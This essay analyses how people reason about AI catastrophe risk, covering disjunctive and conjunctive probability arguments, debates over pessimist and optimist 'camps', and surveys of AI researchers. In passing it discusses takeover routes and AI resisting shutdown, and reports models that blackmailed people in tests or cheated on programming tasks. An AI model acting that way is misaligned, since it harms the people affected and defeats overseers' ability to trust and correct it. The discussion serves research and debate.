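A *disjunctive argument* is an argument that an outcome is likely because any one of several routes would be enough to produce it. Suppose there are five routes to an AI catastrophe: a system escapes human control, terrorists use AI to make a biological weapon, an AI arms race leads to a devastating war, a small group uses AI to seize power permanently, or people gradually hand over every important decision. If each has an independent 30 per cent chance of happening, the chance that none happens is 0.7⁵, or 17 per cent, so the chance of at least one is 83 per cent.

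Suppose a catastrophe could happen by any of five routes. That could be a good reason to expect a catastrophe, but not to expect it by any particular route. Someone who reasons this way should think each route unlikely. If she finds all five nearly certain, this disjunctive argument does not explain her confidence, though belief overkill might.

The 83 per cent also depends on the routes being independent. AI Impacts warns that its ten arguments often do not describe independent scenarios or use independent evidence. The essay *Varieties of doom* describes the different outcomes people mean by AI "doom" as interlocking layers. Suppose that the five routes are possible only if AI becomes much more capable than people, which has a 40 per cent chance, and that each route then independently has a 75 per cent chance. Each still has a 30 per cent chance overall, but the chance of at least one is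 just under 40 per cent. If the five always happened together, the chance of at least one would be 30 per cent.

A pessimist therefore cannot fully rely on both a common cause and many separate routes to disaster. The more the dangers depend on one thing, the more reasonable it is to worry about all of them together, but the less each one adds to the total risk.

Each route must also be enough on its own, and most routes have several steps. AI Impacts notes, for example, that developing a catastrophic weapon does not make anyone likely to use it. If each of the five routes needed three steps, and each step had a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, each route would have a 12.5 per cent chance, and the chance of at least one would be 49 per cent.

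### Chains of necessary steps

A *conjunctive argument* concerns an outcome that requires several things to happen. If a catastrophe requires five independent steps, each with a 70 per cent chance, the chance of all five is only 17 per cent, so the catastrophe is unlikely even though each step is likely.

This is the same calculation as before, since 17 per cent was also the chance that none of the five routes would lead to disaster. A disjunctive argument for catastrophe is always a conjunctive argument for survival, because people survive only if they avoid disaster on every route. The arithmetic supports neither optimists nor pessimists, but how someone divides up the question can greatly change the answer.

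Carlsmith's case for taking AI risk seriously is conjunctive. He broke the path to catastrophe into six premises, estimated the probability of each, and multiplied the estimates to get about 5 per cent by 2070. He later raised this to more than 10 per cent. He acknowledged that the answer might depend on the number of premises, and tried versions with fewer premises and versions framed as arguments for survival.

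People tend to avoid extreme probabilities when they know little about a claim. Someone who answers "fifty-fifty" to every question will put the chance of catastrophe at 6 per cent if it needs four steps and 0.4 per cent if it needs eight. If they hear instead about four routes, any one of which would be enough to cause catastrophe, they will put the chance at 94 per cent.

Another common mistake is to forget that the steps may be linked. Each step should be given its chance of happening *if the earlier ones have happened*. If the first of five steps has a 70 per cent chance, and each later step has a 90 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 46 per cent. Using 70 per cent for every step would wrongly give 17 per cent.

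In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne allow for this. They identify four things that could save humanity: scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, governments could ban the research, powerful AI could have goals that do not lead it to destroy us, or people could reliably detect and disable systems whose goals would. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. ("Destroyed" here includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.) The table gives their sample estimates of the chance that each safeguard works if those before it have failed.

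| View | Scientific barriers | Ban | Safe goals | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |
| Has most faith in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Has most faith in safe goals | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |

The strong optimist is nine times as confident as the pessimist in each safeguard, but the pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is 6,561 times as high. So two people can differ enormously about the risk even if neither has overlooked a fact. Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's figures because they think each safeguard faces serious problems, and they conclude that the chance of destruction is at least 5 per cent.

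They also say that starting from survival shifts the burden of proof to people who doubt the risk, who must then explain how humanity will survive instead of just finding gaps in other people's stories of disaster. This may help in a debate, but it doesn't change the probability. It does change what people notice, because a list of safeguards leads them to think about how each could fail, while a list of steps to disaster leads them to think about what could prevent them. The best check is to estimate the risk both ways. Someone who gives each of the five routes a 30 per cent chance and each of the four safeguards a 50 per cent chance of working has put the risk at both 83 and 6 per cent, and needs to reconsider at least one of the lists.

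### Many arguments for one conclusion

If a catastrophe could happen in several ways, different people might fear it for different reasons. Some critics find this suspicious. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who rejects much of the usual case for AI risk, wanted to write a rebuttal of it. In *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (Barnett, 2023), he asked effective altruists for the best article or set of articles arguing that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century was above 10 per cent. He had considered replying to Carlsmith, but worried that Carlsmith did not represent effective altruists because his original estimate was only 5 per cent.

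In March 2025 Barnett and Ege Erdil contrasted AI risk with tariffs in *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a podcast episode by Epoch AI, a research organisation where they both worked. Erdil said that if you asked 100 economists why tariffs are usually a bad idea, they would all give essentially the same argument, about comparative advantage and gains from trade. But people who expect AI to kill everyone give very different arguments for it, which he called "in general a sign of motivated reasoning". Barnett added that any one of the arguments might be sound, but he found it suspicious that so many different arguments led to the same conclusion.

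Erdil made the same complaint about economists who think AI will have little effect on growth. Some expect heavy regulation, some bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy, and others think growth depends on good institutions. By contrast, he said, his own belief that AI will transform the economy rests mainly on one argument, which economists developed without AI in mind.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a later essay by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), makes the milder accusation that there is "no standard argument to respond to". The lack of a standard argument makes a critic's job harder, but it does not imply that anyone is biased. In an essay included in *Against doom and pause AI*, a LessWrong guide to sceptical writing, 1a3orn takes a position closer to Erdil's, that people accept the conclusion more because it is a compelling idea than because of any particular argument.

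Erdil's inference works only if the pessimists' arguments are distinct and few of them would be enough on their own to justify pessimism. Doctors asked why smoking is dangerous might mention lung cancer, heart disease or emphysema, and nobody would accuse them of motivated reasoning. Some of the arguments about AI may also be the same argument in different words. AI Impacts says that several of its ten arguments use different concepts to describe the same path to the same catastrophe.

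The comparison with economists has another flaw. Economists could have disagreed about tariffs and still been economists, whereas "doomers" are by definition people who expect doom, so the group excludes anyone who studied the arguments and rejected them. Their agreement on the conclusion is therefore no evidence of bias.

What pessimists do when they give up an argument would be more revealing. If a pessimist stops believing in one route to catastrophe, her overall estimate of the risk should usually fall, at least slightly. *Varieties of doom* claims that people who stop believing in one outcome just shift their anxiety to another. If that is common, it would support Erdil's accusation much better than the variety of arguments does, but the essay's claim is an impression, not a measurement.

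Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares answer a related challenge on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), though they do not mention Barnett or Erdil. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, they imagine a reader who has heard many hopeful and many frightening stories about AI, and so settles on a middling probability.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this reader to someone considering a prediction that in 200 years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. A writer could invent hundreds of stories that end this way, but the outcome would still be very unlikely, because something so specific will not happen unless the most powerful forces in the world are trying to bring it about. They think the same is true of a future in which superintelligent AI is good for people. Their replies to hopeful stories "all echo each other" because each story depends on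 the future following one narrow path.

This is a good answer to anyone who counts stories. It also partly answers Erdil, because it means that these two pessimists apply one central argument to many cases. But it does not explain why other pessimists have different arguments. If the central argument is wrong, all the replies that depend on it fail together, so adding more of them does not strengthen the case.

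Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also requires good futures to be *improbable*, not just a small share of the futures someone could describe. *Counting arguments and AI* objects that such reasoning would also prove that a phone's autocorrect cannot work, because it could choose so many wrong words. Autocorrect works because its designers did not leave the choice of word to chance, and developers do not choose an AI's goals at random either.

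The dispute therefore depends on how well training can control an AI's goals. Yudkowsky and Soares think that current methods give people very little control, and compare training to evolution, which produced human tastes that nobody could have predicted. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution could shape behaviour only through genes, while training directly adjusts all of a model's weights. They think training is more like raising a child, who will probably come to believe that lending money at interest is wrong if everyone around them believes it. This is a question of fact, and better evidence about how training works would do more to settle it than counting stories or arguments.

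### Facts that cut both ways

A person can also make a one-sided case by citing only some of a fact's implications. For example, an AI that learned mainly by imitating people would probably acquire ordinary human values along with human skills, which would make it safer by default. In the discussion of Barnett's 2023 question, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who is generally worried about AI takeover, said he felt "reasonably optimistic" about language models that only imitate. But such an AI would probably also be less capable, since it would have few examples of superhuman ability to learn from. Cappelen and colleagues mention a related concern, that there may not be enough human writing to train future models.

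Both effects are reassuring to someone who only wants to predict whether there will be a catastrophe, because a weaker AI is also less dangerous. They conflict when the question is whether to delay AI. The lower danger helps optimists argue that delay is unnecessary, but a less capable AI would also cure fewer diseases, so pessimists can reply that less would be lost by waiting.

Suppose an optimist accepts that AI that learns mainly by imitation has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and a 20 per cent chance of transforming medicine, while AI that learns mainly in other ways has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and an 80 per cent chance of transforming medicine. He can be 90 per cent confident that AI will be safe or 80 per cent confident that it will transform medicine, but not both, because the first requires him to be certain that AI will learn mainly by imitation and the second requires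 him to be certain that it won't.

Given what the optimist accepts about imitation, his two estimates contradict each other, and no further evidence about AI could make both of them right. This is a worse problem than having too many beliefs that agree, because eight independent beliefs that all favour one side could all be true, even if that is unlikely.

He could avoid the contradiction by arguing that imitation limits AI less than he had thought. Millions of copies of a system with only human abilities, working quickly, might achieve a great deal. But Cappelen and colleagues raise this possibility as a danger, because millions of human-level systems in control of much of the economy and many weapons might also be able to overpower people.

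He might also say that AI gets its values from imitation and its greatest abilities from elsewhere. The Deep Dish's *AI doom highlights* describes language models as trained almost entirely to predict text, with only a little reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. That is no longer true of the leading models, which developers also train extensively by reinforcement learning. This training can produce abilities that imitation could not, but it also weakens the reason to expect humanlike values, so the optimist would need to explain why those values will persist through it.

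On the podcast, Erdil accepted an inconvenient combination of this kind, though he did not attribute it to imitation. He thought that chatbots had better values than the average person but that models were poor at carrying out plans. He gave the example of Anthropic's model Claude, which took about 72 hours to get out of one cave in a Pokémon game despite having information from online guides about what to do. He therefore expected AI to take about 30 years to become able to do every job that people can do remotely. Models have become much better at long tasks since then, so this estimate now looks too cautious, but he did not claim that AI was both safe and about to transform the economy.

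Pessimists can also apply the point about imitation to only some of the evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because developers trained it to imitate people and to seem friendly. But they cite models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on programming tasks or praised Hitler as evidence of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all human faults. Imitation could therefore explain this behavior as well as the friendliness.

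Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that bad behaviour is more informative because developers were trying to prevent it. Such behaviour is a good reason to think training does not fully work, but it does not show the models' goals are alien.

Good behaviour must also count as evidence, even if it is weak. Erdil considers a defence that pessimists could offer, that their theory is like a prediction that an earthquake will hit San Francisco within a year. An earthquake would confirm the prediction at once, but a quiet month would hardly weaken it. He doubts that the comparison fits, because he thinks pessimists' earlier writings made claims that existing models can already test. But he adds that even a theory of this kind should lose a little support when no proof appears. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that models have dangerous hidden goals, and that if they do, researchers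 had a 20 per cent chance of finding clear proof by now. If she would have treated such proof as decisive and researchers have found none, her estimate should fall slightly, to 44 per cent.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen accuses pessimists of a more basic inconsistency. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks public figures' arguments into their premises, he thinks they imagine an AI clever enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or blind rule-following could derail it. This is a fair criticism of anyone who expects a superintelligent AI to misunderstand a simple instruction, but not of someone who expects it to understand what people want and not care.

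Erdil and Barnett say that pessimists once expected two problems: specifying human values precisely enough and getting an AI to act on them. They say language models have largely solved the first. A pessimist whose estimate of the risk depended on both should now lower it, even if she still thinks the second is very hard.

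## Whether belonging to a camp is evidence of error

People who hold a one-sided package usually share it with many others. A *camp* is a group of people who give the same answers across many questions, as American liberals and conservatives often do about abortion, guns and the minimum wage. Some philosophers think that belonging to a camp is a reason for someone to doubt her beliefs, but another argues that it should make her more confident in them. These philosophers write about party politics, but AI experts also form camps, so the arguments may apply to them too.

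### The argument that neither camp is right

Michael Huemer, in *Why people are irrational about politics* (2016), accepts that it would be easy to explain why a single camp agrees on unrelated issues. If affirmative action is just and abortion is permissible, people who are good at finding the truth will tend to believe both. But this does not explain why a second camp rejects both. Ignorant or careless people are more or less guessing, so they should be right about some issues and wrong about others.

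Hrishikesh Joshi, in *What Are the Chances You’re Right About Everything?* (2020), develops this into a fuller argument:

1. The issues that divide the camps are unrelated.
2. The camps give opposite answers, so if one camp is right about all these issues, the other is wrong about all of them.
3. No psychologically plausible way of forming beliefs would make people reliably wrong about unrelated issues.
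4. So probably neither camp is right about everything, and the members of both should lower their confidence.

Joshi compares politics to a hard physics exam. Physicists' answers would cluster around the truth and everyone else's would be scattered, so there would be only one cluster. People in a second cluster that got everything wrong would have to be *anti-reliable*, meaning they do worse than they would by guessing.

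Joshi (2025), in *Zetetic intransigence and democratic participation*, points out that if our opponents are anti-reliable, meaning wrong more often than right, we should become less confident whenever they agree with us, even about whether the airport car park needs expanding. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question should drop to 86 per cent on learning that people who are right only 40 per cent of the time agree with her. Hardly anyone treats agreement from the other side this way, so it is strange to think of one's opponents as anti-reliable.

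Joshi uses a survey by Simon Cullen to show that the camps exist. Cullen asked 406 paid online participants how far they agreed with nine claims about abortion, carbon taxes, illegal immigration, same-sex marriage, the minimum wage, gun control, affirmative action, policing and business regulation. Support for a higher minimum wage correlated at 0.44 with the belief that the police unfairly target African Americans, about as strongly as height correlates with weight among male students. A single component, roughly a left-to-right scale, explained 44.2 per cent of the variation in the nine answers. If the answers had been unrelated, the best single component would have explained little more than 11 per cent.

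The camps are still fairly loose, since more than half of the variation lies outside that scale. If wages and policing had been yes-or-no questions with evenly split answers, a correlation of 0.44 would mean that people gave matching answers 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Many people therefore hold mixed views, and Joshi's argument applies only to those who hold all of one side's views and are very sure of them. He suggests that they become less confident and look for the best evidence on the other side, rather than pick four or five beliefs and switch sides on those. His reason is that each camp may have responded sensibly to the part of the evidence it saw.

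### How one mistake can spread

Joshi accepts that people can be reliably wrong when all their answers result from a single error. He imagines an engineer designing a spaceship to land on the moon. She thinks gravity there is 2.62 metres per second squared, when it is really 1.62, so she will miscalculate the best trajectory and much else. Similarly, if libertarianism is false, a libertarian will be wrong about public healthcare, unemployment insurance and housing subsidies. But the questions in each example are related, because their answers all depend on the same belief.

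Joshi doubts that one belief connects the nine issues in the survey. Many liberals give special weight to helping the poorest, but he argues that this priority doesn't determine their views on wages, immigration and affirmative action. Someone could share it and still oppose a minimum wage because they think it puts poor people out of work. Religion may well connect conservative views on abortion and same-sex marriage, but it has little to do with business regulation. There would be no special problem if one principle accounted for all nine issues, but if it took five separate principles, we would still have to explain why the other camp was wrong about all five.

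A general weakness in one camp's thinking could also make it anti-reliable. Low intelligence would not, because it should produce scattered mistakes. Distrust of experts might, but neither side distrusts experts on everything. Joshi says that conservatives are often closer to economists' views on economic policy than liberals are, while liberals are more likely to take astrology seriously.

Joshi thinks the most promising defence comes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that conservatives care much more than liberals about loyalty, authority and sanctity. If these concerns mislead people, conservatives will go wrong on the issues that raise them. Conservatives can reply that liberals are blind to part of morality. Joshi also worries that Haidt's questionnaire measures sanctity by asking about things like chastity, when liberals may feel something similar about wasting food or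 damaging the environment.

In *Interthematic Polarization*, Finnur Dellsén replies to Joshi that camps can form across unrelated issues without any special psychological mechanism. Suppose you think someone is wrong about climate change. He has probably reasoned badly or relied on misleading sources, and either makes it somewhat more likely that he is also wrong about whether a vaccine causes autism. It is therefore reasonable to trust him less about vaccines, and to trust people who agree with you about the climate more. If everyone does this, camps will form. The camp with the worse sources will be wrong repeatedly because its evidence is misleading.

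This is a good answer to Joshi's claim that nothing plausible could make a camp reliably wrong. The engineer's core error can be trusting the wrong people, which leads to errors on unrelated subjects. But this should worry people in camps, since anyone who was wrong about the first issue will have chosen the wrong people to believe about the rest. Dellsén also claims only that people who agree with us are *somewhat* more reliable, which doesn't justify being very sure of everything one's own side believes.

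Kevin Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that people can also drift into a camp through a series of reasonable steps. He gives the example of a word puzzle with missing letters, which may or may not have a solution. Someone who finds a solution becomes certain that there is one, while someone who finds none may have missed it and so stays near 50 per cent. Over many such puzzles, a person's average confidence that there is a solution will rise, and she can predict this. Standard probability theory rules out a predictable rise, because failing to find a solution should lower her confidence enough to offset the gains from finding one. Dorst rejects that standard for evidence that is hard to interpret. He thinks arguments work like these puzzles when people spot flaws more easily in the other side's case than in their own. If he is right, members of a camp may be rational and still end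 up with false beliefs.

### Hedden's reply

In *The Rational Partisan*, Brian Hedden argues that learning you are in a camp should make you more confident that you are right about everything. He imagines a large population answering several unrelated yes-or-no questions. Independent thinkers all have the same better-than-even chance of getting each question right, and one person's mistakes are unrelated to another's. Everyone else picks an opinion leader at random and copies all of that leader's answers. The leaders are independent thinkers who are no better informed than the others.

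Suppose there are seven questions and each independent thinker has a 60 per cent chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all seven right is 0.6⁷, or 2.8 per cent, and the chance of getting all seven wrong is 0.4⁷, or 0.16 per cent. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 independent thinkers.

| Mistakes | Different sets of answers with that many mistakes | People giving each set |
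|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 280 |
| One | 7 | 187 |
| Two | 21 | 124 |
| Three | 35 | 83 |
| Seven | 1 | 16 |

Most independent thinkers make at least two mistakes, but they make different ones, so the fully correct set of answers is more common among them than any other single set. If many people share some other set, they probably got it from a leader. Hedden concludes that when there are two camps, one consists of followers and the other of independent thinkers who are right about everything.

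A camp member who cannot tell which camp is right should think she has about a 50 per cent chance of being right about all seven questions, up from 2.8 per cent. But if the camps disagree about all seven, her confidence in each answer should fall from 60 per cent to 50 per cent. Both figures are 50 per cent because her answers are now either all right or all wrong. Hedden accepts this result, so he and Joshi disagree less than they first appear to. Unless she has further evidence, a member of either camp should be unsure about every question that divides them.

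The 50 per cent figure also assumes that she can learn nothing from the sizes of the camps. Only 280 of the 10,000 independent thinkers have a perfect set of answers, so a leader with 2,800 followers would have a camp ten times as large. A randomly chosen member of the two camps would have about a 9 per cent chance of being in the right one.

Hedden mentions other evidence that could help her. If she remembers copying a leader, she is in the wrong camp and should switch to the other camp's answers. The pattern of answers could also help. Among independent thinkers, sets of answers gradually become less common the further they are from the perfect set, while followers all give exactly the same answers as their leader. This difference no longer helps if followers copy most but not all of their leader's beliefs.

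A harder problem is that the followers in this model shouldn't be wrong about everything. Their leader gets an average of 4.2 of the seven questions right, and has only a 1 in 610 chance of getting them all wrong. Hedden answers that people notice only the issues on which the camps disagree. American liberals and conservatives both oppose slavery and accept that drivers need licences, so nobody thinks of these as political issues. If there were 20 questions, a leader would be wrong about eight on average, and those eight would become the subject of political debate. The followers would look anti-reliable even though they were right 60 per cent of the time.

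Hedden's model answers Joshi's claim about anti-reliability, but it makes the camp that is right about everything very hard to find. With 20 questions, only about 37 in every million independent thinkers would get them all right. Hedden acknowledges that this camp need not be large or prominent, and need not be either main American party. His model therefore gives loyal Democrats or Republicans little reason to think their own party is that camp.

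In response to several other objections, Hedden argues that his conclusion can still hold when followers outnumber independent thinkers. It can also hold when questions have more than two possible answers, as long as people are more likely to choose the right one than any other. He suspects the model is unrealistic in many ways, but says his conclusion requires only a body of independent people who are better than chance on each question.

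Both parts of that requirement matter. If people had a 40 per cent chance of being right about one of the seven questions, the most common set of answers would include a mistake on that question. If everyone relied on the same source, each person could still have a 60 per cent chance of being right on each question, but they would all make the same mistakes. The whole population would then form one camp, with a 2.8 per cent chance of being right about all seven.

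Hedden also assumes that followers do as well on average as people who think for themselves. Elise Woodard's *What's Wrong With Partisan Deference?* gives reasons to doubt this in real politics. In one study she cites, the probability that partisans would choose the policy closer to their own values fell by more than 0.3 when they learned which party supported which policy. In another, when people's view on an issue no longer matched their party's, 53 per cent of the changes that followed were to the view and 28 per cent to the party. These studies measure whether people's choices fit their values, not whether their beliefs are true, but they suggest that people often follow a party out of loyalty.

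### What counts as unrelated

The philosophers in this debate define unrelated issues in different ways.

| Source | Two issues are unrelated if |
|---|---|
| Huemer | neither belief, if true, would be evidence for or against the other |
| Joshi | a position on one does not commit you to any position on the other |
| Dellsén | learning that one claim is true would not in itself make the other more plausible |
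| Hedden, first version | a position on one gives you no rational pressure to take a particular position on the other |
| Hedden, second version | the claims are probabilistically independent, given only the evidence that bears directly on them |

Hedden objects that Joshi's definition counts too many issues as unrelated. Supporting publicly funded healthcare does not commit anyone to supporting publicly funded schools, but views on the two naturally go together. Against Huemer, he argues that the existence of camps can itself connect two issues. If one camp is right about everything, learning that its view of abortion is true is evidence that its view of gun control is true. His second version therefore leaves out evidence about who believes what, though he admits that it may be impossible to separate this cleanly from other evidence.

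Under Joshi's definition, whether AI progress will be fast and whether AI will be hard to control are unrelated questions, because believing the first does not commit anyone to believing the second. But fast progress leaves less time to solve the control problem, so the questions are related under every other definition in the table. Those definitions are more useful here, because even a loose connection can make it reasonable for people's answers to correlate.

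### Which AI questions are unrelated

Many of the beliefs that divide AI experts are closely related. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 experts how far they agreed with nine statements. The most strongly correlated beliefs included that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Someone who accepts the claim about goals has a good reason to accept the other two, since a system with no goals has no reason to resist being turned off. An expert who accepts all three is like Joshi's libertarian, whose views on healthcare and housing come from one principle. Statements with a weaker logical connection to these, such as that AI systems may have welfare that matters or that safety work wastes time, were not among the most strongly correlated.

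In the wider debate, the speed of AI progress affects the questions of control, institutions and delay, but these three questions are less closely related to each other. For example, whether training gives an AI the goals its developers want has little bearing on whether a pause in one country would let another take the lead.

Joshi's argument is much weaker for three roughly unrelated questions than for nine. An independent thinker with a 60 per cent chance of being right about each question has a 6.4 per cent chance of getting all three wrong. Ordinary mistakes could therefore account for many of the people on the wrong side, so neither camp has to believe that the other is anti-reliable.

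### Whether one error could explain a camp

The best candidate for a core error about AI is misjudging how much control training gives developers over a system's goals. If pessimists underestimate that control, they will also overestimate how likely AI is to seek power or resist being turned off, and optimists will make the opposite mistakes if they overestimate developers' control.

A bad habit of judgement could affect an even wider range of questions, including ones on unrelated subjects. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* accuses many machine-learning researchers of assuming that everything will go well until they see overwhelming evidence that it won't. An optimist could accuse pessimists of the reverse assumption. The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a contest in which AI experts and skilled forecasters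 estimated risks to humanity. It suggests that the two groups disagreed mainly about method, specifically how to weigh what is unusual about AI against how rarely new technologies have caused catastrophes. Someone who gets that balance wrong could misjudge both the control problem and governments' response to it.

Joshi discusses a similar idea in politics, that conservatives pay more attention to threats than liberals do. He points out that this helps in a dangerous world and hurts in a safe one, so the difference does not show which side is right. Likewise, a person who is gloomy about AI will be right about several separate questions if the truth about all of them is bad. If the truth is mixed, gloomy and cheerful people will both be wrong about some of them.

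But a general tendency to expect the worst cannot explain all of either package. Typical pessimists are gloomy about control and institutions but not about delay, and typical optimists are the reverse. Someone gloomy about everything would expect a pause to lead to deaths or to help less careful rivals. A mistake about training has no bearing on what rivals would do during a pause, so it does not explain the beliefs about delay either. Belief overkill is a better explanation, because in each camp the belief about delay supports the policy its members already favour. Trusting the same people about both questions could also produce this pattern.

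### How far people follow opinion leaders

Nobody seems to have measured how much of either camp's agreement on AI comes from following prominent figures. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* assumes that leading researchers' views will influence others who work on AI safety and governance, and gives this as a reason to publish the full range of those views. Field's sample shows how shared training could make people seem more independent than they are. Most of its AI safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who had never met.

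Erdil complains that pessimists give very different arguments for the same conclusion. If he is right, that is evidence that they aren't simply copying everything a leader believes, but they could still have accepted a leader's conclusion and found their own arguments for it. Optimists may also follow investors, executives or scientists whose general outlook they share.

Hedden's model assumes that people choose leaders without regard to what those leaders believe, which is unrealistic for AI. Someone who is already worried about catastrophe is more likely to read pessimists and apply to a safety fellowship, and someone who is excited about the technology is more likely to join a company that builds it. Each then hears more from people who agree with them. Dellsén's argument implies that using agreement to decide whom to trust can be reasonable, but when people do this, a camp's size is a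 poor indication of how many people reached its conclusions independently.

The number of independent thinkers may also be too small for Hedden's result to help. If 100 of them answered seven questions, we would expect fewer than three to get everything right, and about two to give each of the seven sets of answers with one mistake. That difference is too small to show which camp was right.

The assumption that people make unrelated mistakes is probably the least realistic one for AI, because experts on both sides see much of the same public evidence and few of them can see what companies are developing privately. In Hedden's model, a person should be almost certain of any answer that both camps share. But the You On AI Field Guide reports that both groups in the forecasting tournament greatly underestimated near-term AI progress. The skilled forecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent probability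 to AI test results that then occurred.

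## What surveys show about AI optimists and pessimists

A survey could measure belief overkill about AI directly by asking separate questions about the speed of progress, control, governments' response, benefits and the downsides of delay. Respondents would also say whether each answer makes them more or less inclined to support a pause. Researchers could then count how often people see considerations on both sides, as Baron did with his conflict score.

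Researchers would also need to know which answers ought to go together. One way to find out is to ask people whether learning that AI was easy to control would change their minds about whether a pause would help rival countries. Suppose most say no, but those who think AI is easy to control are also much more likely to think a pause would help rivals. The pattern could not then be explained by respondents treating one claim as evidence for the other.

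Trust in the same writers could still explain why respondents hold these beliefs together. To test whether changing one belief changes another, researchers could show a random half of the respondents new evidence that AI is hard to control and see whether their opinion about rival countries shifts too. Finucane and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the risks and benefits of nuclear power.

The main surveys of opinion on AI risk are narrower than this. They cover overall outcomes, a few closely related beliefs, or dangers without benefits. But they give some idea of how often people hold beliefs that fit poorly with their own side's views.

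### What AI researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these surveys. In autumn 2023, 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading venues took part. About 68 per cent were "net optimists", meaning that they thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. Respondents could meet this definition without thinking a catastrophe unlikely, and 48 per cent of the net optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Among net pessimists, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely *good* outcomes.

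About a third of respondents expected AI to turn out well on balance but also saw a real chance of disaster. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of two camps, each certain of the outcome.

A single probability gives less information about how people judge the separate considerations, because it combines them all. For instance, an optimist who gives each of Cappelen and colleagues' four safeguards a 60 per cent chance of working would put the risk at about 2.6 per cent. That is below 5 per cent, even though the optimist thinks each safeguard could easily fail. Some of the 52 per cent of net optimists who put the risk below 5 per cent may reason like this, and others may see no danger at all.

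A higher figure isn't proof of mixed beliefs either. Someone may answer "10 per cent" out of modesty, without having any particular danger in mind. A pessimist can give a 20 per cent chance to an extremely good outcome and still hold every part of the typical pessimist's package, since very capable AI would do a lot of good if people somehow managed to control it.

Other answers in the survey show more clearly that optimists and pessimists share some views. More than half of respondents thought that "substantial" or "extreme" concern was warranted about each of six scenarios, including the spread of false information, authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality. Two-thirds of the sample were net optimists, so many of the worried respondents must have been too. Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but broadly agreed that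 research on reducing the risks deserved higher priority.

All these numbers are rough, and the answers vary with how a question is worded. Respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues also asked half the respondents for the chance of a milestone by a given year, and the other half for the year in which it would reach a given chance. For the "every task" milestone, answers to the first question put even odds 34 years away, and answers to the second put them 17 years away. Since wording can double the estimated wait, the difference between a 4 per cent and a 6 per cent chance of disaster should not carry much weight.

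Readers can also mistake what a question was about. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, runs a continuing panel of AI experts called LEAP. A report from the panel originally gave 23 per cent as the probability of a "rapid progress" scenario by 2030, but the experts had been predicting what share of the panel would say that the scenario best matched events. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the wording after a critic pointed out the error.

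Who answers a survey affects its results even more. The median researcher in the 2023 survey gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the mean was 16.2 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University was asked a closely related question before the event began, and the median answer was in the 40 to 60 per cent band. The Harvard question was worded slightly differently and asked more than two years later, but most of the gap probably comes from who chooses to attend such an event. A survey that recruited half its respondents there and half at a machine-learning conference would find two camps regardless of how people in either group reasoned.

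Grace ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods described the results as coming soon.

### Tools and agents

Field's survey of 111 experts comes closer to a direct measure, because it asked about nine separate beliefs. Field found two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool, wanted AGI sooner and thought others exaggerated the danger. People in the other saw it as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.)

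The clusters are looser than those descriptions suggest. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. On evenly split yes-or-no questions, a correlation of 0.25 would mean that people gave matching answers only 62.5 per cent of the time. Some links were stronger, but a link alone does not mean that nearly everyone held both beliefs.

Part of the correlation also comes from combining different professions. The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

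| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

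Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, but they strongly rejected both the second and third statements. Even if those two beliefs were unrelated among safety researchers and among everyone else, combining the groups would produce a correlation of about 0.15. Ruling this out would require looking for the clusters within each profession, which needs a much larger sample.

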